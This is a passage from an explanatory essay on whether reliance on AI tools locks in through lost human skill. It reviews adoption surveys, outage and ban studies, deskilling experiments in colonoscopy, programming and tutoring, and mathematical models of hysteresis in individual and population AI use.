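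Payment data and surveys of other groups give higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment data and reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in the United States used generative AI for work in November 2025. *How many Americans are using AI* (USAFacts, 2026) cites a June 2025 Census survey in which 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months.

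Much of this use was still limited in late 2025 and early 2026. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer areas of their business, such as marketing or IT. Firms like these have probably invested little in AI and could stop using it without losing much.

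The Census figures show one apparent fall in the share of large firms using AI, from around 14% to 12% in the summer of 2025, which some commentators took as a sign of a slowdown. That November, the Census Bureau changed its question from the use of AI "in producing goods or services" to its use in "any of its business functions". Figures from before and after the change aren't comparable, but the new series rose from about 30% of large firms in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, so the dip was either brief or due to sampling error. In October 2026 the bureau also replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for it. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that more firms then answered that they did not know whether they used it.

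Total adoption can also rise while some firms stop using AI. The Census Bureau surveys the same firms every twelve weeks, so it could count how many stop and how many of those later start again. Those counts would be better evidence about lock-in than the total.

Firms sometimes abandon AI projects. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies had dropped most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. The average company surveyed scrapped 46% of its trial projects before putting them into regular use, and so before paying most of the cost of adoption. The payments company Klarna partly reversed its adoption of AI at a later stage. In 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later it was recruiting people again, after its chief executive told Bloomberg that quality had suffered, but it kept the assistant.

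### What happened when AI became unavailable

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), using the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, so some programmers may have recovered because they regained access to ChatGPT.

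Even the initial drop is doubtful. Kreitmeir and Raschky later analysed more than 36,000 programmers in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so few firms can have invested much in it.

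Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that share trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. Some investors had apparently come to rely on ChatGPT and did not immediately switch to another method, though an outage of a few hours gives them little reason to.

A longer gap came in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Customers could use other companies' models in the meantime, so few had to stop using AI. Even a full record of who switched and who came back would therefore measure lock-in to a model or supplier, and would provide little evidence of lock-in to AI itself.

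Even if every model had disappeared for those 19 days, the firm in the earlier example would have lost only about $6,000 in savings. It would not have spent $36,000 restoring its old way of working, and would have resumed using AI as soon as it could. Such a quick return shows that the habit of using AI survives a short interruption, but not whether working without AI is also a stable state. To test that, researchers would need a withdrawal long enough for firms to rebuild their earlier practice, and would then need to see whether those firms took up AI again at the old price.

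## Loss and relearning of individual skill

A firm that gives up AI needs staff who can still do the work without it. Suppose a translator loses access to an AI tool and translates a contract poorly the next morning. The sudden change may have disrupted her routine, in which case she will recover after a few pages. She may never have learned to translate contracts, because the tool always handled them. Or she may once have translated them well and lost the ability through disuse.

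People use "deskilling" for several things, but only the loss of a skill that a worker once had could be part of a hysteresis loop. The state variable would be her *unaided skill*, meaning how well she works without a given tool, and the driver would be that tool's availability. Her skill would have to stay low even after the tool became as scarce or expensive as it was when she was still good at the job. A loss that she could reverse with a few months of practice would not be enough.

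### How unused skills fade and return

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 data points from 53 studies of people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the average loss in these studies was close to zero just after training and about 1.4 standard deviations (d = −1.4) after a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person would do worse after that year than about 92% of people fresh from training.

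Mental skills that depend on accuracy faded faster than physical skills that depend on speed. Krakauer fitted curves to published averages and estimated that mental skills reach half of their eventual loss in about 48 days, and physical skills in about 106. These figures are rough because they rest on averages, and they describe people who had recently finished training. Someone with twenty years of practice may forget more slowly.

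Airline pilots show a similar difference between mental and physical skills. In 2014 Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand quite well despite rarely doing so, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next.

The evidence on satellite navigation is more limited. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported that drivers who relied on it more had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. Krakauer points out that the heavier users had not started with a poorer sense of direction, which makes it less likely that bad navigators simply used the device more. But Dahmani and Bohbot retested only 13 drivers, and did not test whether giving up the device improved their memory.

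People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables, which are easy to forget. When he relearned a list a month later, he needed about a fifth less time than at first. Psychologists therefore distinguish how well a memory is stored from how easily a person can retrieve it at a given moment. A skill that is stored but hard to retrieve can come back with practice.

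### Worse performance just after the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the others worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

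| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that check by asking the AI for answers. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap in correct answers was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

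The whole session took about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget fractions. The control group had just practised on 11 problems unaided, while 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Much of the gap may therefore be due to the AI group's lack of warm-up rather than a loss of skill.

People who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results do not show that hints are harmless. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, though neither group had received answers from an AI. The non-users were presumably more able or more motivated to begin with, in ways that three easy pretest questions did not reveal.

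Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and say they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. They suggest that it could build on itself, because quick answers make unaided work feel slower and people then ask for help again. They did not measure this possible reinforcing feedback.

A study in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) followed people over several weeks as they used AI to check claims. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using the AI declined over the weeks, so the short-term effect may grow with repeated use. If they were losing the skill itself, their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help from the AI, should also decline over the weeks. The study detected no improvement in that measure, but this leaves open whether it fell or stayed the same.

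People may not notice that they are doing worse. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants who had worked with AI did not reliably outperform people who had never had it when both groups worked unaided, but they rated their success in that round more highly. People who overestimate their unaided skill have less reason to practise.

### Skills that people never learned

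In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, mostly junior engineers, learning Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Participants completed two coding tasks with or without an AI assistant and then took a quiz. Anthropic, which published the research, reports average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. According to InfoQ (2026), participants who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

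These programmers could not have lost their knowledge of Trio, because they had none at the start. The same applies to the students in a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, which involved nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot, some with a version designed to tutor them, and some with neither. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127%, according to The Transmitter's *Many students want to learn to use artificial intelligence responsibly*. On a later test without AI, the tutored students did no better than the control group, and those who had used the unrestricted version did 17% worse.

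In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 participants solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. They tested participants before, during and after a phase in which some could click a button to learn one object's position from a simulated AI that was always right. These participants lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points per click. Everyone then solved more puzzles alone.

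All groups became faster. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. Cheap help therefore seems to have slowed learning without reversing it. The slowing is uncertain, because the difference between the groups with cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, p < 0.10). Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time thinking before asking for help improved more, but found no clear link between improvement and the number of requests.

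None of these three studies followed people long enough to see whether those who had used AI caught up. In a 2025 randomised trial by André Barcaui, cited by Liu and colleagues, undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework did worse on a later test of what they remembered. That is evidence of a more lasting gap in knowledge, but again the students were learning the material for the first time. Even if no individual loses a skill, missed learning could still do lasting harm to a profession if its juniors never become experts.

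Some kinds of help improve learning. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than people who practised without it, although people asked to predict the effect expected the tool to impair learning. Lira and colleagues argue that the tool can provide a good, personalised example just when the writer needs it. A cover letter is short and conventional, so one good example can teach much of what there is to know, but this is probably less true of debugging a program.

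The design of the tool also affects whether people lose skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how they were using AI scored about as well on an unaided test as people who had never had AI help, but no better. Preventing a loss of skill seems to be easier than improving it.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

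Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra work may have tired the doctors or left them with less time. Osmani also doubts that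 such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

The colonoscopies done with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. If doctors had only become less attentive when working without AI, one would not expect the detection rate with AI to fall. Perhaps the patients or working conditions had also changed, though this smaller drop was not statistically significant after adjustment.

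*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises the less convincing objection that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant decline in other measures of detection. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small to confirm a drop of that size. The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, but these may be easier to see.

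In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that the doctors' performance changed but call the change "skill reallocation", because a doctor who can rely on the AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating". They could not have observed a recovery, because the centres were still using AI on other days.

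A longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline. Their hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and they compared more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even when working without AI, while the others did not change. However, the research team included developers of the AI system, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

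Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, came closest to measuring recovery. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
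|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. This is reassuring, but the estimates are imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the 95% range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was gone. The study again had no comparison group, so the less experienced doctors' general progress could have hidden a loss of skill.

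Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right, and that deskilling fades once the AI is gone. This is plausible, but they did not observe it. All the colonoscopies in the middle period used AI, so nobody knows whether the doctors' unaided skill dipped and then recovered or never dipped at all. The first weeks after the AI was removed could provide a clue, but the first 20 colonoscopies by each of the six experienced doctors would give a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a drop like the Polish one could easily go unnoticed.

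### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have raised the availability of an AI tool, lowered it again and tracked the same people's unaided skill throughout. Krakauer proposes such a test for a model in which skill collapses at one level of availability and recovers only at a much lower one. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) also note in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* that existing experiments do not establish lasting losses of skill.

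A test for hysteresis should compare a person's unaided skill at the same intermediate level of tool availability, before and after a period of full availability. The tool could work for none of the person's tasks, then for a random half of them, then for all, then for half again, and finally for none. With hysteresis, unaided skill could be high in the first period of half-availability and low in the second, and it would stay low however long the second period lasted. Removing the tool completely would not be enough to test for hysteresis, because everyone would then have to practise and skill could recover even in a system with hysteresis, just as Lake Veluwe cleared once its phosphorus had fallen far enough.

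An experiment to test for this feedback would have to let participants ignore the tool, because the supposed feedback depends on people choosing to rely on it more as their skill declines. If participants were forced to use the tool, the experiment would measure only their loss of skill.

Each period would also have to be long. If half of the eventual loss of mental skill happens in 48 days, about 6% of that loss is still to come after 192 days. Five periods of that length would take more than two and a half years, and relearning might take longer than forgetting. A shorter version could use the test for divergence. Half of the participants would spend six months with full access to the tool and half with none, and then everyone would have it for half of their tasks.

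Every unaided test is also practice and could preserve the skill under study. To limit this, researchers could keep the tests short and test a different random subset of each group every month. A few unaided warm-up tasks before each test would help separate a lost skill from the brief disruption that Liu and colleagues measured. A control group that never had the tool would show how much people improve or forget for other reasons.

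Existing records make it hard to isolate AI's effect on skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. That is long enough to observe both loss and relearning, but Yao had to infer AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Programmers who had simply improved would show some of the same signs.

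## Models in which reliance on AI has two stable states

No experiment has yet traced a hysteresis loop in unaided skill, but in 2026 researchers published several models in which one can appear. Most of the models share a reinforcing feedback in which people who hand work to AI lose skill, and the less skilled they are, the more attractive handing over the next piece of work becomes. As in the cubic equation, this feedback produces two stable states only if it is stronger than the damping, and the models are most useful for working out when that is the case.

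### One person and one tool

Krakauer describes a single person with two quantities that run from 0 to 1. One is unaided skill, s. The other is reliance, x, the share of the steps in a task that the person hands to the tool. With his baseline numbers, the equations are

ds/dt = (1 − x)(T − s) − 1.2xs

dx/dt = 3aσ(1 − x) − (1.1 − a)x

In the first equation, the steps that people do themselves raise their skill towards a ceiling, T, and the steps they hand over lower it. In the second, the driver, a, is the availability of the tool, and σ is the temptation to use it. Temptation is near 0 when skill is high, one half at s = 0.5, and near 1 when skill is low. The last term represents people giving up the tool, and it grows as the tool becomes less available.

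When a = 0.6 and T = 1, a person can settle at a skill of 0.99, handing over about 1% of the steps, or at a skill of 0.19, handing over about 78%. An unstable resting state lies between them, at a skill of 0.67. If availability, a, rises slowly, the skilled state disappears in a fold at a = 0.87, and skill drops to about 0.07. Skill recovers only after a falls below 0.38.

People who learn a task before getting the tool can have more access to it without becoming dependent. Someone who starts using the tool with no skill becomes dependent once availability passes 0.38, the level at which the dependent state first exists. Thorough training beforehand raises this limit to 0.87. Two people with the same access can therefore end up in opposite states if only one of them learned the task before getting the tool.

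Krakauer calls the ceiling T the tool's *transparency*, the fraction of its workings that a user can rebuild in their own mind. He puts T at 0.93 for a map and 0.25 for satellite navigation, but these are estimates, not measurements. If T is well below 0.5, skill can never rise enough to weaken the temptation, and even experts become dependent.

This last result depends heavily on how Krakauer set up the equations, which apply the ceiling even to work that people do without the tool. According to the first equation, if a navigator with a skill of 0.9 owned a satellite navigator but never switched it on, their skill would fall to 0.25 despite daily practice. Krakauer avoids this case by assuming that nobody starts above the ceiling, and he does not model people who work without tools. Real navigators can also learn from maps and street signs, so an opaque tool does not necessarily limit what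 they know.

He also adds a cost of acquiring the skill, C, which slows learning and makes skill harder to maintain. As C rises, the two folds move closer together, and they merge when C is about 0.86. Above that value there is no hysteresis, but at that value even a person with no access to the tool reaches a skill of only about 0.73, and any access lowers it further.

The second stable state also depends on how sharply temptation responds to skill. In the baseline, temptation rises from 10% to 90% of its maximum as skill falls from 0.68 to 0.32. If the response were half as steep, the equations would have a single resting state at every level of availability. The steepness is an assumption, and the result depends on it as much as on the rates of learning and forgetting.

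Krakauer grades the evidence for each part of his model. He rates it as strong for the claims that unused skills decay and that relying on a tool leads to more reliance, but as "moderate; indirect" for the claim that there are two stable states. The evidence for that last claim comes from aviation, where pilots who seldom fly by hand lose confidence and so prefer the autopilot. This is a reinforcing feedback, which does not by itself show that there are two stable states.

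He extends the idea to a population in which each person either learns a skill or relies on a tool. The feedback is different here because he assumes that the tool fails more often when fewer people use it. With his numbers, everyone ends up learning the skill if more than about 41% have it at the start, and nobody does if fewer have it. If the failure rate did not depend on the number of users, everyone would choose whichever option cost less. A general AI model has customers in many professions, so one profession's choices would probably have little effect on the model's reliability.

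### A population that copies success

Frigerio and colleagues model a population without that assumption. A person who works without AI earns b_h × s, where s is their own skill. A person who uses AI earns b_a − cx, where x is now the share of the population using AI. The term cx represents crowding. AI-assisted work tends to look alike, so it loses value as more people produce it. The driver is b_a, the basic benefit of using AI.

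Each person's skill moves towards 1 while they work without AI and towards a floor, η, while they use it:

ds/dt = ε(1 − s) without AI

ds/dt = ε(η − s) with AI

From time to time, people compare their earnings with those of someone chosen at random, and are more likely to copy that person's choice if it pays better. They also occasionally switch for no reason, at a rate m. Adoption then changes as

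dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b_a − cx − b_h s_h) + m(1 − 2x)

where s_h is the average skill of those now working without AI. They are more skilled than the rest because they have been practising. By how much depends on ρ, the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people switch. Once the population has settled,

s_h = 1 − (1 − η)x/(1 + ρ)

Substituting this into the adoption equation and setting dx/dt to zero gives the benefit at which each level of adoption can persist:

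b_a = b_h − Gx − m(1/x − 1/(1 − x)), with G = b_h(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c

G is the net feedback, the amplification from lost skill minus the damping from crowding, like k in the cubic. If b_a rises steadily with x, each benefit corresponds to one level of adoption. Two stable states require the curve to fall somewhere. Its slope is −G + m(1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²), and the expression in brackets is smallest at x = ½, where it equals 8. The condition for two stable states is therefore

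b_h(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m

Frigerio and colleagues use b_h = 1, η = 0, c = 0.25 and m = 0.002. The condition becomes 1/(1 + ρ) > 0.266, so two stable states exist at some values of b_a only if ρ is below about 2.76. The table shows where the folds lie.

| ρ | Threshold of return (b_a) | Threshold of adoption (b_a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
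| 2.8 | None | None |

The first row shows the result of treating everyone as having the population's average skill. A simulation of 4,000 people with their own skills, at ρ of about 1, produced a much narrower loop that agreed well with the predicted range of 0.79 to 0.96. Tracking individuals makes the range almost three-quarters narrower than in the first row. People who have kept working without AI remain good at it even when the average has fallen, so they are still worth copying.

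If mental skills reach half of their eventual loss in 48 days, ρ = 1 means that a person's present choice helps predict their later choices for about ten weeks, and ρ = 2.76 means that it does so for about six months. In this model, habits that last longer than about six months prevent collective lock-in.

With 40% of people using AI, average skill is 0.60 whatever the value of ρ, but the distribution of skill depends on ρ. If ρ is 0.03, nearly everyone has a skill close to 0.60. If ρ is 3, most people are either highly skilled or have lost almost all their skill. These two populations would look the same in a survey that reported only adoption and average skill.

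The condition also implies that if AI users kept at least 47% of full skill, there would be only one stable state at ρ = 1. It also implies that more varied AI output, which weakens crowding, makes adoption harder to undo. Reducing c from 0.25 to 0.10 lowers the threshold of return from 0.79 to 0.65 but hardly changes the threshold of adoption.

### The lone holdout

A closely related model in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) makes it clearer why the two thresholds respond so differently. People again copy those who earn more. A person working without AI earns an amount equal to their own skill, s, and an AI user earns b. The first version of the model has no crowding or random switching.

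Suppose everyone is an expert with a skill of 1, and one person tries AI. Others tend to follow if AI yields more than expert work, so the population adopts it when b is above 1. Nobody has lost any skill yet, so the speed of erosion doesn't affect this threshold.

Now suppose that everyone has used AI for so long that their skill is 0, and one person stops using it. Their payoff is almost nothing at first. Their skill grows with practice, but they may return to AI before they are worth copying, and anyone who copies them also starts from 0. Working without AI spreads only if each person who stops using AI is copied by more than one other person, on average, before returning to it. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when such a person's skill, averaged over their time without AI, exceeds the payoff from using AI.

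In the main example (ρ = 0.4), people reconsider their choice about once per time unit and copy the other person about half the time, so a holdout returns to AI at a rate of about 0.5. Skill recovers at a rate of 0.2, so the average skill of holdouts is roughly 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. The exact threshold is slightly higher, at 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts tend to give up first. In simulations with 20 holdouts among 10,000 people, the chance of a return to unaided work vanished between b = 0.30 and b = 0.34.

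People therefore switch to relying on AI only when its payoff rises above 1, but abandon it only when the payoff falls below about 0.32. Between these thresholds, both states are stable. Without skill erosion, both thresholds would be 1.

Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold of return from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of erosion does not affect the threshold, because a holdout in a fully dependent population has already lost all skill. This argument depends on skill eventually falling to zero. If AI users kept some of it, as they do in the game by Frigerio and colleagues when η is above zero, holdouts would begin relearning with some skill.

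The speed at which skills erode affects how easily a mixed population tips. At b = 0.6, the boundary between the two basins lies at 71% adoption if skills erode at half the speed of relearning, 59% if the speeds are equal and 48% if erosion is twice as fast. These figures apply only when people's skills have adjusted to their habits; otherwise, adoption alone does not determine the outcome. Lambiotte simulated populations that all began with 70% adoption and an average skill of 0.6. Some abandoned AI and others adopted it completely, depending on how skill was divided between AI users and people working without AI. A given amount of skill affected the outcome about three times as much among people working without AI as among AI users, whose skill kept eroding until they went back to working without it.

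### How long a temporary advantage must last

A population made up entirely of experts has no AI users to copy, so in experiments where the benefit changes, Lambiotte lets people choose at random in 2% of their decisions. A few people are then always trying the other option, which narrows the range with two stable states from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82.

The benefit of AI then rises temporarily from 0.6 to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, before returning to 0.6. When the increase lasted 15 time units, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed with AI afterwards. Increases this short are safe overshoots, like those in the climate models. At 16 units, 30% of the populations stayed with AI, and from 17 units all of them did. If people reconsider their choice about once a week, 17 units is about four months.

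Here the speed of erosion does affect how long the increase must last to lock a population in. The increase had to last about 37 units with the slowest erosion that Lambiotte tried, and about 11 with the fastest. Rarer random choices also delay lock-in, because adoption starts from a smaller group of users.

In another set of simulations, the loop was wider when the benefit changed faster. The benefit rose steadily from 0.1 to 1.2, stayed there for a time and then fell at the same speed. When each rise or fall took the equivalent of 70 years, adoption crossed one half at a benefit of 0.86 on the way up and 0.45 on the way down, close to the folds. When each took two years, the crossings were at 1.11 and 0.19, and nearly two-thirds of the width of that loop was due to delay.

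### Contagion and foresight

Some modellers treat the use of AI as a contagion. In a basic epidemic model, a habit spreads if each user passes it on to more than one other person before quitting, and otherwise dies out, so there is only one stable outcome in either case. For two stable states to exist, something else has to strengthen the habit as it spreads. In *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus*, Solé, Ruffini and colleagues (2026) divide people into non-users of language models, users, and people who have become persistently dependent on them. They find that social transmission, recovery and collective reinforcement can together produce tipping points and lock-in.

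Wang's model in *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* has two stable states without assuming any loss of skill. It describes people who turn to chatbots for advice and emotional support. In the model, relying on a chatbot weakens people's relationships with one another, and weak relationships make them more likely to take up AI and slower to give it up. A population in which most people rely on one another can therefore recover from small disturbances but tip into widespread reliance on AI after a large one. Wang derives a condition for this, which is not met if human contact rebuilds relationships much faster than AI use erodes them.

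In most of these models, people react to their present situation. In *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), whoever decides how much AI a worker uses instead foresees the loss of skill and maximises output over time, giving later output less weight. The benefit of AI has a part that is the same for every worker and a part that grows with the worker's skill at a rate β. When β is above 1, AI adds most to the output of skilled workers, so they use it most. Heavy use lowers their skill, which reduces their use, and all workers with the same potential settle at the same skill level. When β is below 1, the least skilled workers use AI most, so losing skill leads to more use and further loss. If this feedback is strong enough, there are two basins of attraction.

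In their example, a worker's full potential is a skill of 5. A worker who starts below about 1.67 ends up with no skill, and one who starts above it reaches 5. But their formula gives 1.67 only if the decision-maker places no value on future skill. At their stated discount rate of 10% a year, a worker with no skill would produce a discounted total of 25 by practising without AI and only 15 by delegating everything for good, so a far-sighted worker would practise. The example is therefore better evidence that short-sighted decisions can create a second stable state than that rational planning can.

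Caosun and Aral define the "trap" in their title as a worker being worse off over a lifetime than if AI had never been adopted, which is different from having two stable states. In one example, a manager who expects to stay for three years has the worker use AI for 26% of the work, whereas a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The manager's choice may be bad for the worker, but β is 1.3 in this example, so there is only one stable state, and the worker's skill would return to its full potential if the AI disappeared.

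### What the second state depends on

The most important assumption is how the value of AI depends on the user's skill. In the models by Frigerio and colleagues and by Lambiotte, experts and novices get the same payoff when they use AI, so losing skill lowers the payoff of unaided work but not of AI-assisted work. Lambiotte also tested a version in which skill raises the payoff of AI. With some crowding and random switching, the range of b with two stable states was 0.24 wide when skill did not affect the payoff of AI. It shrank to 0.14 when AI users received a fifth of the benefit that skill brings in unaided work, and to 0.05 when they received two-fifths.

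Whether experts or novices gain more from AI probably depends on the tool. Caosun and Aral cite a 2026 study by Sarkar in which less experienced programmers accepted more suggestions from autocompletion, but experienced ones accepted more from AI agents. Accepting a suggestion doesn't necessarily mean benefiting from it, but if experts gain more from agents than novices do, the move from autocompletion to agents could weaken the feedback.

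The model of a single person has two stable states even without imitation. Imitation makes returning harder, because people decide whom to copy by what others earn, without considering what they would earn themselves. An AI user who copies a skilled colleague earns only what their own eroded skill allows. Someone who expected to recover might put up with a few months of low income. When people copied only those who earned more, with random switching as before, Lambiotte found that the range narrowed only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.20.

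Both population models also treat the quality of AI as fixed or as changed from outside the model. But AI has been improving, and in tasks where it already has a higher payoff than expert work, Lambiotte's model without crowding has only one stable state, full adoption. The threshold of return would then matter only if AI became much more expensive, less reliable or unavailable. Frigerio and colleagues add that relearning may become harder after long disuse. Their equations leave this out, and it would make a return more difficult.

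None of these researchers estimated the thresholds from data on people using AI. Krakauer chose the parameters that produce the availability of 0.38, and a manager could not look for that value in a workplace. It also can't be compared with the payoff of 0.32, because the two numbers are on different scales.

### Tests the modellers propose

Krakauer suggests raising and then lowering the availability of a tool. To test for divergence, he also suggests teaching two groups the same material in opposite orders. One group would learn the skill before getting the tool, and the other would get the tool first. His model predicts that the groups would end up in opposite states even with the same access to the tool.

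Frigerio and colleagues propose combining records of AI use with tests of unaided skill. Where people stick with their choice about using AI for longer, the gap in skill between users and others should be wider, and the distribution of skill should eventually have two peaks. They also derive a relation that could be checked with a single survey of a settled population: the gap should equal the variance of skill divided by (1 − η)x(1 − x). If 40% of people used AI (x = 0.4), the floor η were zero and the variance were 0.12, the gap should be 0.5. A good match would support their equation for skill, but it would not show whether there are one or two stable states, because the relation holds in both cases.

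Lambiotte predicts that a population's ability to return to unaided work depends more on the skill of non-users and recent adopters than on total adoption or average skill. Lambiotte also predicts that a temporary advantage of AI will have lasting effects only if it lasts longer than a critical duration. A software company could test the second prediction by giving separate firms free access for one month, three months or a year and then charging them all the same price. If use fell back after the short offers but stayed high for years after the long ones, that would be good evidence of two stable states, provided the researchers also measured unaided skill and ruled out the firms' sunk costs as the reason.

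## Loss of shared knowledge and of the training of experts

People who lose a skill can relearn it from colleagues, teachers and reference works, as long as these still exist. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) modelled how AI could deplete this shared knowledge even while it improves individual decisions.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

In the model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case and is worthless to a doctor who does not understand the disease.

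A doctor who works hard on a case learns about the patient, which helps with the decision at hand, and also a little about the disease, which helps colleagues and successors. These are the private and public signals in the model. AI also provides information about the patient, so doctors have less reason to make the effort. In the basic version of the model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge, so the public signal weakens as doctors make less effort.

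The state variable, X, is the precision of the community's general knowledge, or one divided by the variance of its errors. It changes from one period to the next according to

1/X(t + 1) = 1/(X(t) + λne) + Σ²

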